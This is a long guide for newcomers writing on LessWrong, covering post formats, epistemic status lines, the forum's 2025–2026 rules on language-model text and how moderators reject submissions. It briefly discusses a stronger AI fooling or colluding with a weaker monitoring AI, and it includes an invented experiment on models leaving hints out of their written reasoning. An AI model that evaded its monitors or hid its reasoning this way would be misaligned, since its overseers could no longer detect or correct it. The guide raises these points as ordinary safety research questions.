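A quick take would have been a better choice. The student could have described the model in a sentence, given the copying scores for all the heads, explained the check and linked to the code. An experienced reader could have checked it for obvious mistakes in five minutes. The entry would also have stayed on the student's page, where the student could have added later results.

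A question post would work only if the student had a specific doubt, such as whether a different mechanism could produce the same scores. A comment on someone else's interpretability post would make sense if the result contradicted that post, but otherwise it would be off topic. A full post would take ten minutes to read, and readers would learn only that a well-known mechanism had appeared in one more small model. If the head had not appeared where earlier research predicted it, and the student had repeated the test on several models, the extra detail would justify a full post.

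#### A proposed alignment scheme

Suppose a beginner has drawn up a design for keeping a powerful AI safe, in which a second AI watches the first and shuts it down if it misbehaves. Researchers have studied arrangements like this for years under names such as "scalable oversight" and "AI control". Two of the main worries are that the first AI might fool the second and that the two might cooperate.

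A beginner who doesn't know those names should describe the scheme in three sentences in the open thread and ask for them. If they still have a doubt after reading the existing work, they could write a question post such as "If the watcher is a much weaker model, what stops the stronger one from learning which actions it misses?" A specialist can answer this without studying the diagram.

A full post would probably spend several pages on the scheme and only one sentence, near the middle, on the assumption most likely to fail. Many readers would stop before reaching that sentence. The author might get a few downvotes with no explanation, and could easily conclude that nobody had understood the idea. A quick take would be shorter, but it would have no title, so the few people who work on oversight could miss it. A comment would be suitable under a post about oversight but would look like an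 advertisement under any other post.

### A rule for choosing

An author can choose a form by considering how much they have read on their question and how long a knowledgeable reader would need before giving a useful reply. They have read enough if they can state the best existing answer and say where they disagree with it or what it leaves unanswered. Preparing a useful reply may take much longer than reading the text, as it did for the interpretability method in the 2023 open thread.

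| | A useful reply takes about five minutes | A useful reply takes much longer |
|---|---|---|
| **The author doesn't know the existing answer** | Comment or open thread entry | Don't post it yet; ask one small question from it in the open thread |
| **The author knows the existing answer and where it stops** | Quick take for a claim or result, question post for a doubt that others may share, comment if it concerns one particular post | Full post, or a question post if the author is stuck |

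Five minutes is only a rough guide. An author who can't decide between two forms should choose the shorter one, because a quick take that gets good replies can still become a full post. An author who can't name anyone who would disagree with them probably belongs in the top row, even if they think they have read enough.

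## Stating the claim and how far to trust it

Whichever form a beginner chooses, a stranger needs to be able to find the main claim, see what supports it and think of a way to check it. If they can, the draft can be rough in most other respects.

*Epistemic Legibility*, a blog post by Aceso Under Glass about writing that is easy to check, includes one claim that is hard to check and one that is easy. The first, "Historically, England was rich", gives a reader nothing to look up. The second gives an exact figure for English GDP in 1700, the tax records behind it, and the method for interpreting them. The blogger made up the figure by banging on a keyboard, so it is probably wrong, but a historian could use the records to show that.

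Authors can make a recommendation easier to check by turning it into a prediction. A guide that the EA Forum used until April 2022 suggested replacing "we should fund X" with a statement that funding X would lead to Y or Z, as long as Q doesn't happen. A reader who disagrees can then say whether they doubt those results or expect Q.

Some people have an idea, aren't sure it's true, go looking for evidence and never publish. In *How To Write Quickly While Maintaining Epistemic Rigor*, johnswentworth tells them to write down why they currently believe the idea instead of hunting for citations. This works well for a first draft, because the real reason is often something readers can examine, such as a single striking example. But other people may have answered that reason years ago, so writers should search for earlier discussion before posting.

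### From blog tag to forum habit

Many authors put an "epistemic status" at the top of a post. *Epistemic status*, an explainer on the EA Forum, uses Urban Dictionary's definition of the term as a short disclaimer about how confident the author is, how much reputation they would stake on the post, and what tests the idea has passed. Maggie Appleton adds that it usually covers how the author came to know what they know.

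The practice began with the blogger muflax, who kept changing his mind. In *Epistemic State* (2011), he explained that he wanted to keep old texts he no longer agreed with, but didn't want readers to think he still endorsed them. So he marked each page with how much he still believed it.

In *About This Website*, Gwern, who writes long essays and revises them for years, credits muflax with the idea. Gwern replaced most of muflax's labels with eight steps from "certain" to "impossible". Most of the words come from Kesselman's list, which was based on the vocabulary of American intelligence reports and gives each term a range of probabilities. "Highly likely", for example, means 86 to 99%.

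Scott Alexander then made the practice widely known on his blog *Slate Star Codex*, where he wrote the line in his own words each time. One of his statuses was "total conjecture". In November 2016, Raemon (2016) wrote in *Epistemic Effort* that he was pleased to see the practice reach critical mass. Raemon is the username of Raymond Arnold, the LessWrong developer who announced shortform.

Two years later he was less pleased, having noticed more and more lines written to be witty. Raemon (2018), in *[Feature Idea] Epistemic Status*, proposed a menu with three labels, "exploratory", "my best guess" and "authoritative", plus an optional box for comments. The commenter quanticle wanted the fixed labels to be compulsory for anyone who used the box, so that readers could compare and filter posts. Another commenter compared this to a multiple-choice test in which every answer is slightly wrong.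 In reply, quanticle said the labels would help readers even though writers would lose nuance.

Readers who know the local jokes can cope with free-text status lines, but another commenter in the thread found the lines so confusing that they felt unable to take part. A newcomer should therefore write a status line that makes sense to someone who has never seen one.

### What the line can report

Most status lines begin with the writer's confidence in the claim, and many express it in words. A commenter under *Epistemic Effort* recalled from the book *Superforecasting* that intelligence agencies had worked hard to choose terms such as "possibly" and "likely", but when someone asked the analysts what probabilities they meant, their answers varied widely.

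A number is clearer, but only if it is attached to a specific claim. "70% confident" above a post with six claims could refer to any of them. Some arguments also have uncertainty built in. For example, someone might recommend working on AI safety because a small chance of success would save an enormous number of lives. They have already accounted for the likely failure, so a percentage for the whole argument would mean little. They could instead give a percentage for the assumption most likely to be wrong, such as 60% that AI will improve very quickly once it reaches human level.

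In 2016, Raemon proposed that writers report how much effort they have put into an idea instead of how confident they are in it. His examples ranged from "thought about it musingly", through five timed minutes of looking for flaws, to a literature review and a randomised trial. He tried the five minutes on the proposal itself and found that even that much serious thought improved it. His questions for those five minutes are useful for any draft, especially "If this were wrong, how would I know?"

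Several readers pointed out that reported effort can be a misleading guide to how far to trust a claim. Five minutes of thought by an economist may be worth more than five hours by a student, and a person can spend weeks on a theory without testing it. Slow writers may also be embarrassed to admit how long they took. An author who reports effort should add any relevant background, for example "I've worked in computer security for five years but spent only an hour on this."

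Readers can usually judge a claim better from the kind of evidence behind it than from the hours the author spent on it. That evidence may be an experiment, a close reading of three papers, a skim of their abstracts, or a hunch. Readers also need to know about any personal stake, such as a job at the organisation that the post praises.

Outside review is easy to overstate. "Three people gave feedback" could mean that three researchers looked for errors and found none, or that three friends enjoyed the post. The author should say roughly who the reviewers were and whether they agreed.

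An author can also name the weakest step in the argument or say what would change their mind. This may be the most valuable part for a beginner, because a reader with ten minutes to spare then knows where to look. A statement covering all these points would be longer than many quick takes, so it is usually enough to give a confidence level, the basis for it and one weak point.

### Reasoning transparency

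Researchers at Open Philanthropy had a more demanding version of the same idea. Muehlhauser (2017), then on its staff, called it "reasoning transparency" and described it as helping readers decide how much an analysis should change their views. He mainly recommended that authors open with a summary that links to the supporting sections, point out which considerations matter most, and say how confident they are in each major claim and what support they have for it.

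A status line usually covers a whole post, but the author may have checked some claims carefully and only half remember others. Muehlhauser also states his confidence in individual claims. In a report on insomnia treatments, he wrote "Supposedly (I haven't checked)" before a claim about a device for measuring sleep. He also said he had found about 70 systematic reviews and thought the list fairly complete, adding in a footnote that he was 70% confident he had missed fewer than five reviews of a certain kind.

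He also described how he had reached his conclusions. For one quick review, he said he had spent less than an hour, had looked only at reviews from the Cochrane Collaboration, a respected medical source, and had run a few searches for articles challenging them. Readers could see what he might have missed. He acknowledged that an earlier report on carbohydrates and obesity hadn't made clear that randomised trials played the largest part in his conclusion.

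All this takes time. Muehlhauser's most extreme example is a charity review by the evaluator GiveWell, with 125 endnotes, and he thinks that level of detail is more work than it's worth for most analysts. One blogger started out putting a probability on every major claim, but found it tiring and soon gave up. In a first post, a beginner could write a status line for the main claim and add a few words such as "I haven't checked this" wherever another claim is much weaker.

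### The first three sentences

In 2023, when submissions were rising quickly, a LessWrong moderator asked newcomers to say in about three sentences who a post is for, what its core point is and, if possible, what its strongest piece of evidence or main argument is. The moderator compared a first post to an admissions essay and admitted that summarising the evidence or argument this briefly is sometimes hard.

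The request makes sense for moderators, who have a queue of long posts and must decide whether each one makes an intelligible claim and whether the site has already dealt with that claim many times. If the claim appears on page four, a moderator has to read four pages to find it, or skim and risk misjudging a good post. LessWrong told new users in a draft guide that a long first submission was more likely to be approved quickly if moderators could quickly see what it was trying to say. Established users can use a literary opening because readers already expect their posts to be worth reading.

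The opening states the claim, and the status line shows how far to trust it. A moderator can't judge a post from "60% confident" without knowing what it claims, and even a clear claim may come from someone who thought of it an hour ago.

The draft guide also asked newcomers to address existing arguments. A newcomer can do this by describing the earlier argument in a sentence, saying which parts seem right, and then naming the step that seems wrong, so that replies can address that step directly. A list of links at the bottom isn't enough, because it doesn't show which step the author disputes. Moderators said at the time that one of the best ways to disagree with a common view on LessWrong was to criticise the reasons people hold it.

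One commenter reasonably objected that such expectations would put off experts in other fields, since LessWrong's earlier arguments are long, scattered and sometimes out of date. A moderator answered that the site had to become stricter because so many new users were arriving. Even so, a newcomer can usually get by with reading the one or two discussions closest to the claim. If they can't find any, they can say where they looked.

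### A worked draft

The following post is invented, and so are its numbers. Its subject is the written reasoning that many language models produce before they answer, which some researchers hope to use as a safety check. The first version begins like this:

> *Epistemic status: just some thoughts.*
>
> People have long worried about their own creations, from Frankenstein to The Terminator. Language models are becoming more powerful every month, and many experts fear that they will deceive us. Models write out their reasoning, and we may have overlooked the simple option of reading it. In this post I explore transparency, trust and what it means to know another mind.

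After some reading and a weekend of work, the author writes a new opening:

> *Epistemic status: I'm 75% confident that, on new questions for the same model, the instruction described below would raise the share of answers that mention the hint by less than 20 percentage points. I tested one small model on 200 questions over a weekend. A friend checked my code, but no alignment researcher has read this. The weakest point is that I judged which answers mentioned the hint while knowing whether the model had been given the instruction.* This post is for people who hope to catch bad behaviour by reading a model's reasoning. I argue that telling a model to mention everything that influenced its answer doesn't make the reasoning much more complete. When I planted hints that changed the model's answers, it mentioned them in 19 of 48 cases without this instruction and 23 of 50 with it. I accept the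 finding of earlier experiments (linked) that models often leave such hints out, but I disagree with a comment beneath them (linked) that suggested this instruction as a fix.

"Just some thoughts" could describe an hour's thinking or a year's research, so the author replaced it with a number. The 75% applies to a particular result on new questions, so someone could repeat the test and check whether the prediction was right. The prediction is also cautious. The share rose from 40% to 46% with the instruction, but with only about 50 cases in each run, chance alone could easily shift the difference by ten points. The data are also too limited to support a claim that the instruction has no effect.

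The author then gave the basis for the number, so anyone who works with large models can see at once that the result may not apply to those models. Without the sentence about the friend, readers might assume that an expert had looked at the experiment, when the friend had checked only the code.

Critics can check the weak point, which is that the author may have counted mentions more generously in one run than in the other. If the post includes the 98 answers, a volunteer can relabel them without knowing which run each came from. If the volunteer finds a difference of 30 points, the author will have to withdraw the claim.

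The new opening drops Frankenstein because a moderator would have read the whole of the old one without finding a claim. Its three sentences state the intended audience, the main point and the strongest evidence, in that order. It is less lively, but that hardly matters at this stage.

The links changed the post most. Researchers have already discussed "Why not just read it?" at length, and a newcomer who presents the question as new will probably have the post rejected. Reading the earlier experiment and the comments led the author to a smaller question that was still open, at least in that discussion. In the last paragraph, the author says they agree with the original result, so readers don't need to defend it.

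Someone with no experiment to report can still use most of this advice. They might write "60% confident that I've understood the argument, based on reading two posts. I haven't looked for replies to either." Text with an epistemic status like that probably belongs in an open thread.

### Whether readers take any notice

Status lines seem to help some people publish. In *Epistemic statuses are lazy, and that is a good thing* (2018), Zuegel said she had begun using them as a hack to share half-baked ideas she would otherwise have kept to herself. She found it hilarious that readers praised her for this, though she also thinks the practice is honest and useful. A commenter on Raemon's 2016 post expected to use a line such as "thought about it musingly" to try out a connection between two ideas without being judged, while letting uninterested readers skip the post.

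The line may also make it easier to write plainly. Raemon described a blogger whose post sounded much more confident than she was. When some readers complained, she said that adjusting her words to seem modest enough made it harder to think. An author like her can argue directly in the post and state her doubts in the line. Another user disagreed, saying that searching for words that matched his confidence helped him work out what he meant. Beginners may gain more from his approach, since they are often still finding out what they think.

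But a disclaimer takes almost no effort to write, so careless authors can use one too. "Just rough thoughts" doesn't excuse a claim that the author could have checked in two minutes, and readers who find the mistake have still lost their time. An author who writes "I haven't looked for earlier work" at least admits the omission, but might do better to spend ten minutes looking.

On the *80,000 Hours* podcast, the journalist Ezra Klein described posts with "epistemic status, 60%" above 5,000 words of aggressive argument. He wondered whether the line makes readers cautious, as intended, or leads them to decide that such a self-critical author must be trustworthy and believe everything.

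The research on how people react to stated uncertainty comes from other settings. Van der Bles and colleagues reported in 2020 that people trusted an estimate less when it came with a verbal statement of uncertainty than when it was stated as plain fact, but their trust in its source didn't fall. If forum readers react the same way, a status line should make them roughly as cautious about a claim as the author intends, and beginners needn't worry much that it will damage their reputation. Other psychologists have proposed that people treat a speaker's confidence as a sign of competence, which would give authors a reason to hide their doubts.

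The 2020 experiments showed members of the public short passages about figures such as unemployment. The uncertainty appeared beside the number, and people responded immediately. On a forum, a reader may see the disclaimer several pages before the claim it applies to, and may repeat the claim weeks later without it. The next person then hears it as something people on LessWrong believe. If the original author notices that others agree, they may become more confident, even though the others are relying on the author's own weekend of work.

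An author can reduce this risk by repeating the doubt in the sentence people are most likely to quote. In the invented post, that sentence could read "In one small model, the instruction made little difference." Someone could still cut the first four words, but only on purpose.

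## Using a language model while drafting

In under a minute, a language model can turn a page of notes into a post with a clear claim, a status line and a three-sentence opening. So moderators can no longer treat tidy prose as a sign that the author has thought the subject through. LessWrong has adopted two policies on generated text since March 2025, and parts of the older one still apply.

### The rules so far

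Gwern proposed a policy on posting language-model writing in *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy*, before LessWrong had one. People could post a model's writing if they presented it as a sample. If they posted it in place of their own, they would have to improve it first, for instance by checking that its references existed. Gwern argued that a comment should never take much less effort to write than to read, since any reader can paste a question into a chatbot.

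LessWrong adopted a similar policy on 24 March 2025. Its moderators asked anyone who used a model for writing to spend at least one minute per 50 words, or 20 minutes on a 1,000-word post, which they thought was long enough to read the text several times and edit it significantly. Authors had to vouch for everything in the result, leave out anything they hadn't verified or didn't understand, and avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. They could put unedited output in a labelled collapsible section if the post made sense with the section closed.

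A moderator later admitted that the style rule had amounted to a ban on using language models. The team had enforced it fairly consistently against new users but very inconsistently against everyone else.

LessWrong announced its current policy in March 2026, together with a new text editor. The policy defines "LLM output" as text that a model wrote, even if a human edited it afterwards, and text that a human wrote but a model substantially edited. The term doesn't cover code or human writing that a model edited only lightly. LLM output in a post must go either in an LLM content block, which is a marked section whose header names the model, or in a collapsible section that contains nothing else.

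Software checks the rest of the post and automatically rejects it if it scores above a threshold for generated text. The team already did this to new users' posts. In March 2026 it extended the check to approved users and said it would lower the threshold.

The announcement's only definition of "substantially" is a footnote that reads, "We'll know it when we see it." Habryka wrote in the comments that a model can edit lines and suggest changes to a few scattered sentences, but that letting it rewrite several sentences in a row or add paragraphs goes too far.

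Newcomers face a stricter rule that is easy to miss. According to the March 2026 announcement, moderators were "pretty unlikely" to approve a new user's post if it consisted largely of content blocks. By August 2026, first-time writers could not include any AI text, according to a note near the top of the older policy page. The page had no such note in April 2025.

The older page's rules for posts by AI agents also still apply. An agent needs a human co-author who puts substantial thought into the post and vouches for it, unless the agent has little-known information that it believes would substantially improve humanity's prospects.

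The EA Forum, which shares code with LessWrong, relied on authors to disclose their use of models until 3 July 2026, when it switched to automatic labels. A label lets readers decide what to do with a post, whereas LessWrong's detector can stop them from seeing it. Anyone posting the same text on both sites should check both sets of rules on the day they submit.

### What needs a content block

Someone writing the invented post about planted hints could use a model at several stages. The March 2026 rule would treat these uses as follows for an approved user.

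| What the model does | Does the text need a content block? |
|---|---|
| Corrects spelling and rewords a few scattered sentences | No |
| Removes the stumbles from a dictated draft | No, if it rewrites little else |
| Finds earlier experiments, which the author reads and describes | No |
| Criticises the draft, after which the author revises it by hand | No |
| Writes the code for the experiment | No |
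| Rewrites the paragraph about the weak point | Yes |
| Turns notes into a draft, which the author edits by hand | Yes |

A first submission should contain none of the model's wording. The note about first-time writers doesn't say whether a model may correct spelling, but an author can avoid the question by asking the model for a list of mistakes and fixing them by hand.

Dictation caused the most confusion when the policy came out. Neel Nanda said he often dictates a rough draft, gives the recording to Google's Gemini with samples of his earlier writing, and edits what comes back. Habryka replied that he hadn't considered transcription when thinking about the policy, and that a dictated post needs no block if the later editing is light. He was also happy for models to suggest moving a section.

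Another user was two-thirds of the way through a long series of posts that they had dictated and Claude had cleaned up. At first the results seemed no worse to them than their normal writing. They later reread the transcripts, found them "basically useless" and rewrote almost every sentence by hand. The drafts would have made sense to the user three months earlier, but not to anyone else. The user mostly blamed their own dictation, which hadn't explained the ideas in enough detail.

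Authors don't need to label research help from a model, but they can't borrow its language. One user asked about the phrase "having reached equilibrium", which a model had used to describe a mental process. The user liked the phrase and wanted to explain it in their own words. A moderator answered more generally that individual terms and useful concepts are fine, and that the rule is about whole phrases, such as the headings chatbots often write.

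A post can follow this rule and still be wrong. LessWrong's moderators featured a post about solar storms whose author had used a model for research. One moderator defended it against complaints about errors, but tentatively accepted that it contained more mistakes than they would have wanted after a reader reported that an expert had called its plasma physics "mostly wrong". The moderator still thought critics were wrong to focus on the use of a model. Another reader agreed that this was ordinary bad research, like trusting a poor website. That seems right, but a beginner in alignment often can't tell which of a model's claims need checking, so the safest course is to open every source the model names.

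A rewritten paragraph needs a block because rewording can change the claim. The invented post says "In one small model, the instruction made little difference." A model asked to make this smoother might produce "Our findings suggest that such instructions have limited impact." The new sentence omits that the result came from one small model, and an author who is skimming could easily miss the change.

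Text that began as a model's draft counts as LLM output no matter how long the author spends on it. One user asked about a model's summary of their conversation with it, which they had heavily edited. A moderator told them to use a block and label it "LLM+Human". For borderline cases, a moderator suggested writing to the team before publishing to ask permission to leave out the block.

### Why LessWrong wants authors to write their own text

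The March 2026 announcement draws on *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (TsviBT, 2025), whose first premise is that readers care about the thinking behind a text as well as the words. If two people publish the same sentence, one after a year of experiments and the other as a guess, a reader should treat the two sentences differently. Readers want to know how the author reached the claim, what ideas they rejected, and how their view changes later.

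The second premise is that, as of 2025, text from a language model has no such thinking behind it. It follows that generated text can't do what human writing does in a conversation. TsviBT concludes that people shouldn't share generated text as if someone had written it, and that readers would be unwise to treat it that way.

Much of the essay is about what a person takes on by asserting something. They stake some of their reputation on the claim, so others can learn how far to trust them on that subject. They can also answer questions, which lets others trace the claim to its source. If Bob and Carol both accuse Alice of dishonesty, but each is only repeating what Eve told them, someone who questions both will discover that Eve is the only witness. Text from a model mixes claims from many unnamed sources, so it can look like a consensus even when nobody is prepared to defend it.

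TsviBT also gives a more practical argument. If the generated text contains something surprising that the author hasn't investigated, the author doesn't know enough to post it. If the author has investigated it thoroughly, they could write something more interesting themselves. If nothing in the text is surprising, there is little reason to post it.

The second premise is the weakest. One commenter thought that talking to a model was enough to refute it. TsviBT replied that models may well have the mental states needed for grammar or for knowing facts about Baghdad, but lack the deeper processes by which people form new concepts. Others pointed out that models can already run investigations and correct themselves. This dispute may go on for years, and models have improved a lot since the essay appeared.

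The forum's rule doesn't depend on who wins this debate. In the announcement, LessWrong's moderator wrote that it is enough to justify the rule that someone other than the named author produced the text. A reader may ask why the author is so confident about a sentence, and the author may realise they never were confident about it. A commenter under TsviBT's essay noted that hiring a human ghostwriter would create the same problem, but ghostwriters cost too much for forums to have worried about them.

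How much this matters depends on the post. Another commenter compared a number that disproves a famous mathematical conjecture with a collection of Vietnam veterans' memories. Anyone can check the number, so it makes no difference whether a model found it, but the memories are worthless if a model invented them.

Many forum posts fall between these cases. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, used Claude heavily on a post that mentioned his unsupervised time online as a teenager. A commenter wondered whether readers could trust personal lines like that. Shlegeris then published his original draft, which contained the lines word for word.

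### Objections to the rule

Nanda thought the definition of LLM output covered too many ways of working. On his reading, he would have had to put blocks around several popular posts, including his guide for beginners in interpretability. He expected readers to take a block as a sign of "slop" (worthless generated text) and skip it. He first proposed a tag showing how much a model had contributed, and then a statement that the author stands by the content as much as if they had written every word.

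A moderator answered that readers couldn't tell from a label such as "50% AI written" which half to believe. A post might say "I was surprised by this result" when nobody had been surprised. A moderator said Nanda's statement was roughly the standard they used themselves, but that they had been surprised by how badly people judge whether it is true of their own posts. High-karma users made this mistake too, though less often than new users.

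The moderators also told Nanda that his posts were fine. The detector had scored all four at 0.0, and Habryka said they didn't look like generated text to him. Nanda said he would be reasonably happy with a rule that allowed text "written or dictated by a human", if it treated his method as light editing, and a moderator thought this sounded reasonable.

Nanda was right about the wording, since anyone who took it literally would have put his posts in blocks. But the moderators have good reason not to rely on an author's promise. Many new users already include one in posts that a language model mostly generated, and a promise takes even less effort to write than an epistemic status.

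Raymond Arnold wanted a stricter policy than his colleagues did. He thought more than three-quarters of LessWrong's users would be making a mistake if they gave a model a significant part in their writing. He would mainly trust people to do this if they had written several posts with at least 100 karma, or obviously could. He worried less about false statements about the author's experiences than about losing the implicit promise that every sentence is worth reading. He would have made the blocks of model-written text look like quotations, so that a distracted reader wouldn't mistake them for the author's own words.

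Habryka wanted the blocks to be unobtrusive because he feared that authors would otherwise avoid using them. The blocks differ from the main text mostly in their font. Several readers of the announcement didn't notice where the block in it ended, and one thought the post had broken its own rule.

#### Writing in a second language

In *Don't Let LLMs Write for You*, Justis Mills (2026) gives a reader's reasons for avoiding generated prose. People who don't understand an idea usually write about it badly, so clear prose used to be evidence of clear thinking. A model can write clearly about a confused idea, add citations to weak sources and invent minor objections for the author to answer. Mills says signs of a model now make him stop reading much sooner than typos or broken English would.

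A scientist who writes in English as a second language replied that this advice doesn't suit most people who publish research. Models let them write almost as quickly as in their first language, without begging a colleague for free corrections. Journals won't accept broken English, and readers tend to think less of its author. The scientist added that nearly all application letters from non-native speakers now have the same bland official style, so readers no longer hold it against anyone, though a letter in a human voice stands out.

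This is a strong objection to a general ban, but it is weaker on a forum where at least some readers prefer rough English to a model's prose. LessWrong's announcement doesn't say how it treats translation. Someone who drafts in Portuguese and has a model translate has done the thinking, but the model has chosen every English word. Such an author should ask the moderators before submitting, or write in short, plain English sentences and accept some mistakes.

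#### Detector errors

Automated detectors may also wrongly flag non-native English writers most often. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English-test essays by non-native speakers, and on average the detectors labelled 61% of the essays as AI-generated. Those detectors are old, and the result can't be applied directly to LessWrong's detector. LessWrong's announcement gives no error rate for it.

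If the software wrongly rejected 1% of human posts, about five authors would be affected in a month like February 2026, when one user counted 507 posts published on LessWrong. An established author could complain and expect to be heard, but a newcomer might conclude that people on the forum disliked their idea. Keeping early drafts and notes would help an author show how they wrote a post, though moderators haven't promised that this will change a decision.

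A commenter told Mills that people who believe they can always spot generated prose never find out about the cases they miss. The commenter had asked two models to review recent blind tests. According to those reviews, most readers did no better than chance, while people with training or a lot of experience did better. Mills answered that if a model's prose can fool him, "we both win". He said his advice was for the many people who wrongly think they use models well, and compared it to telling people not to go cave diving, advice that expert divers can safely ignore.

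### Whether the author still learns

A post can satisfy the moderators but teach its author very little. TsviBT compares publishing generated text to making a video of an AI lookalike exercising. While working as an editor, Mills asked Claude to revise the abstract of an academic paper, and the result looked good. He rewrote it from scratch anyway, and only then noticed that Claude had included unnecessary details and emphasised things that didn't matter much.

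The best-known experiment on this subject is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab. They asked 54 people from universities around Boston to write short essays over three sessions. One group used ChatGPT, another used a search engine and the third had no help. After the first session, 15 of the 18 people in the ChatGPT group couldn't correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just written, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups. By the third session, 6 of the 18 ChatGPT users still couldn't quote their essay correctly.

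The researchers also recorded electrical activity in the brain and found the weakest connections between regions in the ChatGPT group. Weaker connectivity during an easier task doesn't show lasting harm, though press reports made much of the finding. Participants' trouble quoting their own essays matters more for forum posts, because an author who can't remember what a post says will struggle to defend it in the comments. Still, the groups were small, the work appeared as a preprint, participants had only 20 minutes to write an essay on a set topic, and nobody tested whether they became worse writers.

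Bastani and colleagues did test what people could do afterwards, in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025). Nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school practised mathematics in four 90-minute sessions. Some classes used an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some used a tutoring version that gave hints, written with teachers' help, instead of answers, and others had only books and notes. During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those without one, and pupils with the tutoring version scored 127% higher. In a later exam without AI, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without one, and the tutoring group scored about the same as those without one.

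The pupils with the ordinary chatbot didn't think they had learned less. A post that reads well could mislead a beginner in the same way. But the exercises had known answers, so the experiment, like the school studies of writing, is weaker evidence about open questions.

Programming is closer to what many beginners do. Shen and Tamkin, in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), had 52 developers learn an unfamiliar Python library, with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, against 67% for the others, and they weren't significantly faster. People who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do better than those who had it do the work. The participants chose how to use it, though, so the ones who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn. The study came from Anthropic, which sells such assistants and had little commercial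 reason to want this result.

Practising with an AI tool can also improve how well people write without it. *Learning Not Cheating* (Lira et al., 2025) asked adults to practise writing cover letters either alone or with an AI tool. Those who used the tool put in less effort but did better on a later test without it, by 0.40 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.31 in another. The advantage remained a day later. People who only read an AI-written letter, without being able to edit it, did as well as those who practised with the tool, so the benefit probably came from seeing a good example.

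A LessWrong user described learning like this at school. They had insisted that a 250-word summary couldn't be shorter, until the teacher crossed out redundant words in a couple of sentences. The user saw what she had done and cut the rest to about 190 words. Another user replied that examples teach small corrections like this well, but that a complete rewrite doesn't show the learner how to come up with it.

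The experiments fit this distinction fairly well. A cover letter has a standard form, and one good example shows most of it. A model could probably teach a beginner to write a better status line in the same way. But if a model fills in a missing step in an alignment argument, it hides a gap that the beginner would have found by writing the argument out themselves.

The forum's rule about which text needs a block is a poor guide to what helps the author learn. An author who asks a model for the three strongest objections to a claim and describes them in their own words doesn't need a block, but misses a chance to practise finding objections, which is one of the harder parts of research. A model's rewrite of a clumsy paragraph would need a block if published, yet the author might learn something by comparing the two versions.

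For practice, it makes sense to write a complete draft, including the objections, before opening the model. The author can then ask what is unclear or wrong and make the changes by hand. When Mills did this with his abstract, he got two small points back from Claude, agreed with one, and fixed it in his own words. A fourth session of the MIT experiment provides a little evidence for this order. Eighteen participants returned and switched methods. Of the nine who had first written unaided and now used ChatGPT, one couldn't quote their new essay correctly, compared with seven of the nine who had started with ChatGPT and now wrote alone.

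## How a first submission is reviewed, rejected or limited

Moderators review a newcomer's first post or comment and either approve or reject it. Readers then vote on approved work. If the votes go badly, the site's software limits how often the author may post.

### The message to new authors

New authors see a message about the site's standards when they start to write. The 2023 version described LessWrong as somewhere between a forum and a university or academic journal, and called a first post "a bit like an application". In it, the site asked authors for a clear opening, answers to existing arguments, and reasoning in probabilities. It also recommended leaving fiction and poetry until some ordinary posts had been well received. In a separate message, the site asked first-time commenters to be careful about guessing at others' motives and to say what would change their minds.

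One reader said the word "application" would have made them spend too long on a first post, or discard several ideas until they had one they were sure of. Another compared a first post to an orchestra audition and thought a musician who lacks the confidence to apply is not the orchestra's problem. Raymond Arnold (Raemon), speaking for the moderators, sided with the first reader because he worried that the people who read such messages most scrupulously may also be the most likely to have written a good post. After a week, though, the message hadn't obviously reduced the number of people submitting.

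LessWrong's 2023 announcement of its rejection process, *[New] Rejected Content Section*, advises anyone curious about the message to make a new account and try to post something. The message's wording may have changed since then.

### The moderator's decision

Before 2023 the moderators usually handled a weak first post in one of two unsatisfactory ways. They could approve it, perhaps with a downvote, and leave the rest to the voters. Many people then read a post that did them no good, and it stayed in the site's lists and in search results. Or they could block it, but then nobody outside the team could tell whether they had judged it fairly. The moderators admit that they make mistakes and often disagree.

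In *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*, a 2023 discussion, the LessWrong team proposed a compromise that it soon adopted. Moderators now reject weak submissions but display them in a public rejected content section, usually with reasons. Anyone can look there for good work that the team wrongly rejected. Outright spam goes through a different process.

To reject a submission, a moderator ticks one or more standard reasons on a form, and the author receives a longer explanation of each. In 2023 the moderators said they often wrote a more specific message as well, or instead.

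In spring 2023, a moderator estimated that the team was rejecting about nine comments and a few posts a day. Two or three comments a day from newish users met the standard, so roughly one comment in five got through. These figures cover a few weeks, and the standard has changed since then as submissions have grown.

### The reasons and their repairs

The 2023 announcement lists seven standard reasons for rejection. Later rejection notices add two more: suspected language-model text, which newcomers may not submit, and a general statement that the work isn't good enough. The time needed to fix these problems varies a great deal.

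| Stated reason | What the moderator found | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear introduction | The opening doesn't show what the post is for | An hour, if the author knows the main point |
| Off-topic crosspost | An essay from the author's own blog that isn't aimed at LessWrong readers | An hour for a new introduction, longer if the whole essay is written to persuade |
| Gratuitously offensive | Insults or shock for their own sake | Minutes, if there is an argument underneath |
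| Suspected language-model text | Prose that a person may not have written | A message to the moderators if the author wrote it, otherwise a new draft by hand |
| Missing rationality basics | Vague terms, no predictions or no stated uncertainty | An hour to add them, longer if the reasoning changes |
| Earlier discussion ignored | No sign that the author knows the main existing arguments | Several hours of reading |
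| Basic or low-quality AI content | No new point, evidence or good argument | Days or weeks of reading |
| Muddled reasoning | Odd premises, or conclusions that don't follow from them | More reading, and possibly a different claim |
| Doesn't quite meet the bar | No particular fault named | Unclear until the author asks |

If an author spends an hour revising an unclear introduction and still can't state the main point, the reasoning is probably muddled, and a better introduction won't fix that.

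The rejection reason about earlier discussion also covers posts that attack a view without saying who holds it. Adding a link is quick, but the author has to read the linked post to check that someone really holds the view. Moderators suggest searching the site and its concept pages, or asking in an open thread.

When LessWrong rejects an AI post, the most likely reason is basic or weak content, and the wording of that reason has changed. In an older notice for a rejected question, LessWrong sent the author to introductory reading and to the open thread for AI questions, a series that ended in 2023. In a newer notice, which doesn't mention the thread, LessWrong advises authors to try again with something short that focuses on their strongest argument, and admits that this differs from academic habits. The moderators explain that they get many AI essays every day, most of which don't argue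 clearly, and that they don't have time to review them all thoroughly.

An author with one good argument in a 6,000-word essay might succeed just by cutting the rest, but someone whose strongest argument already appears in introductions to the subject has to read more first.

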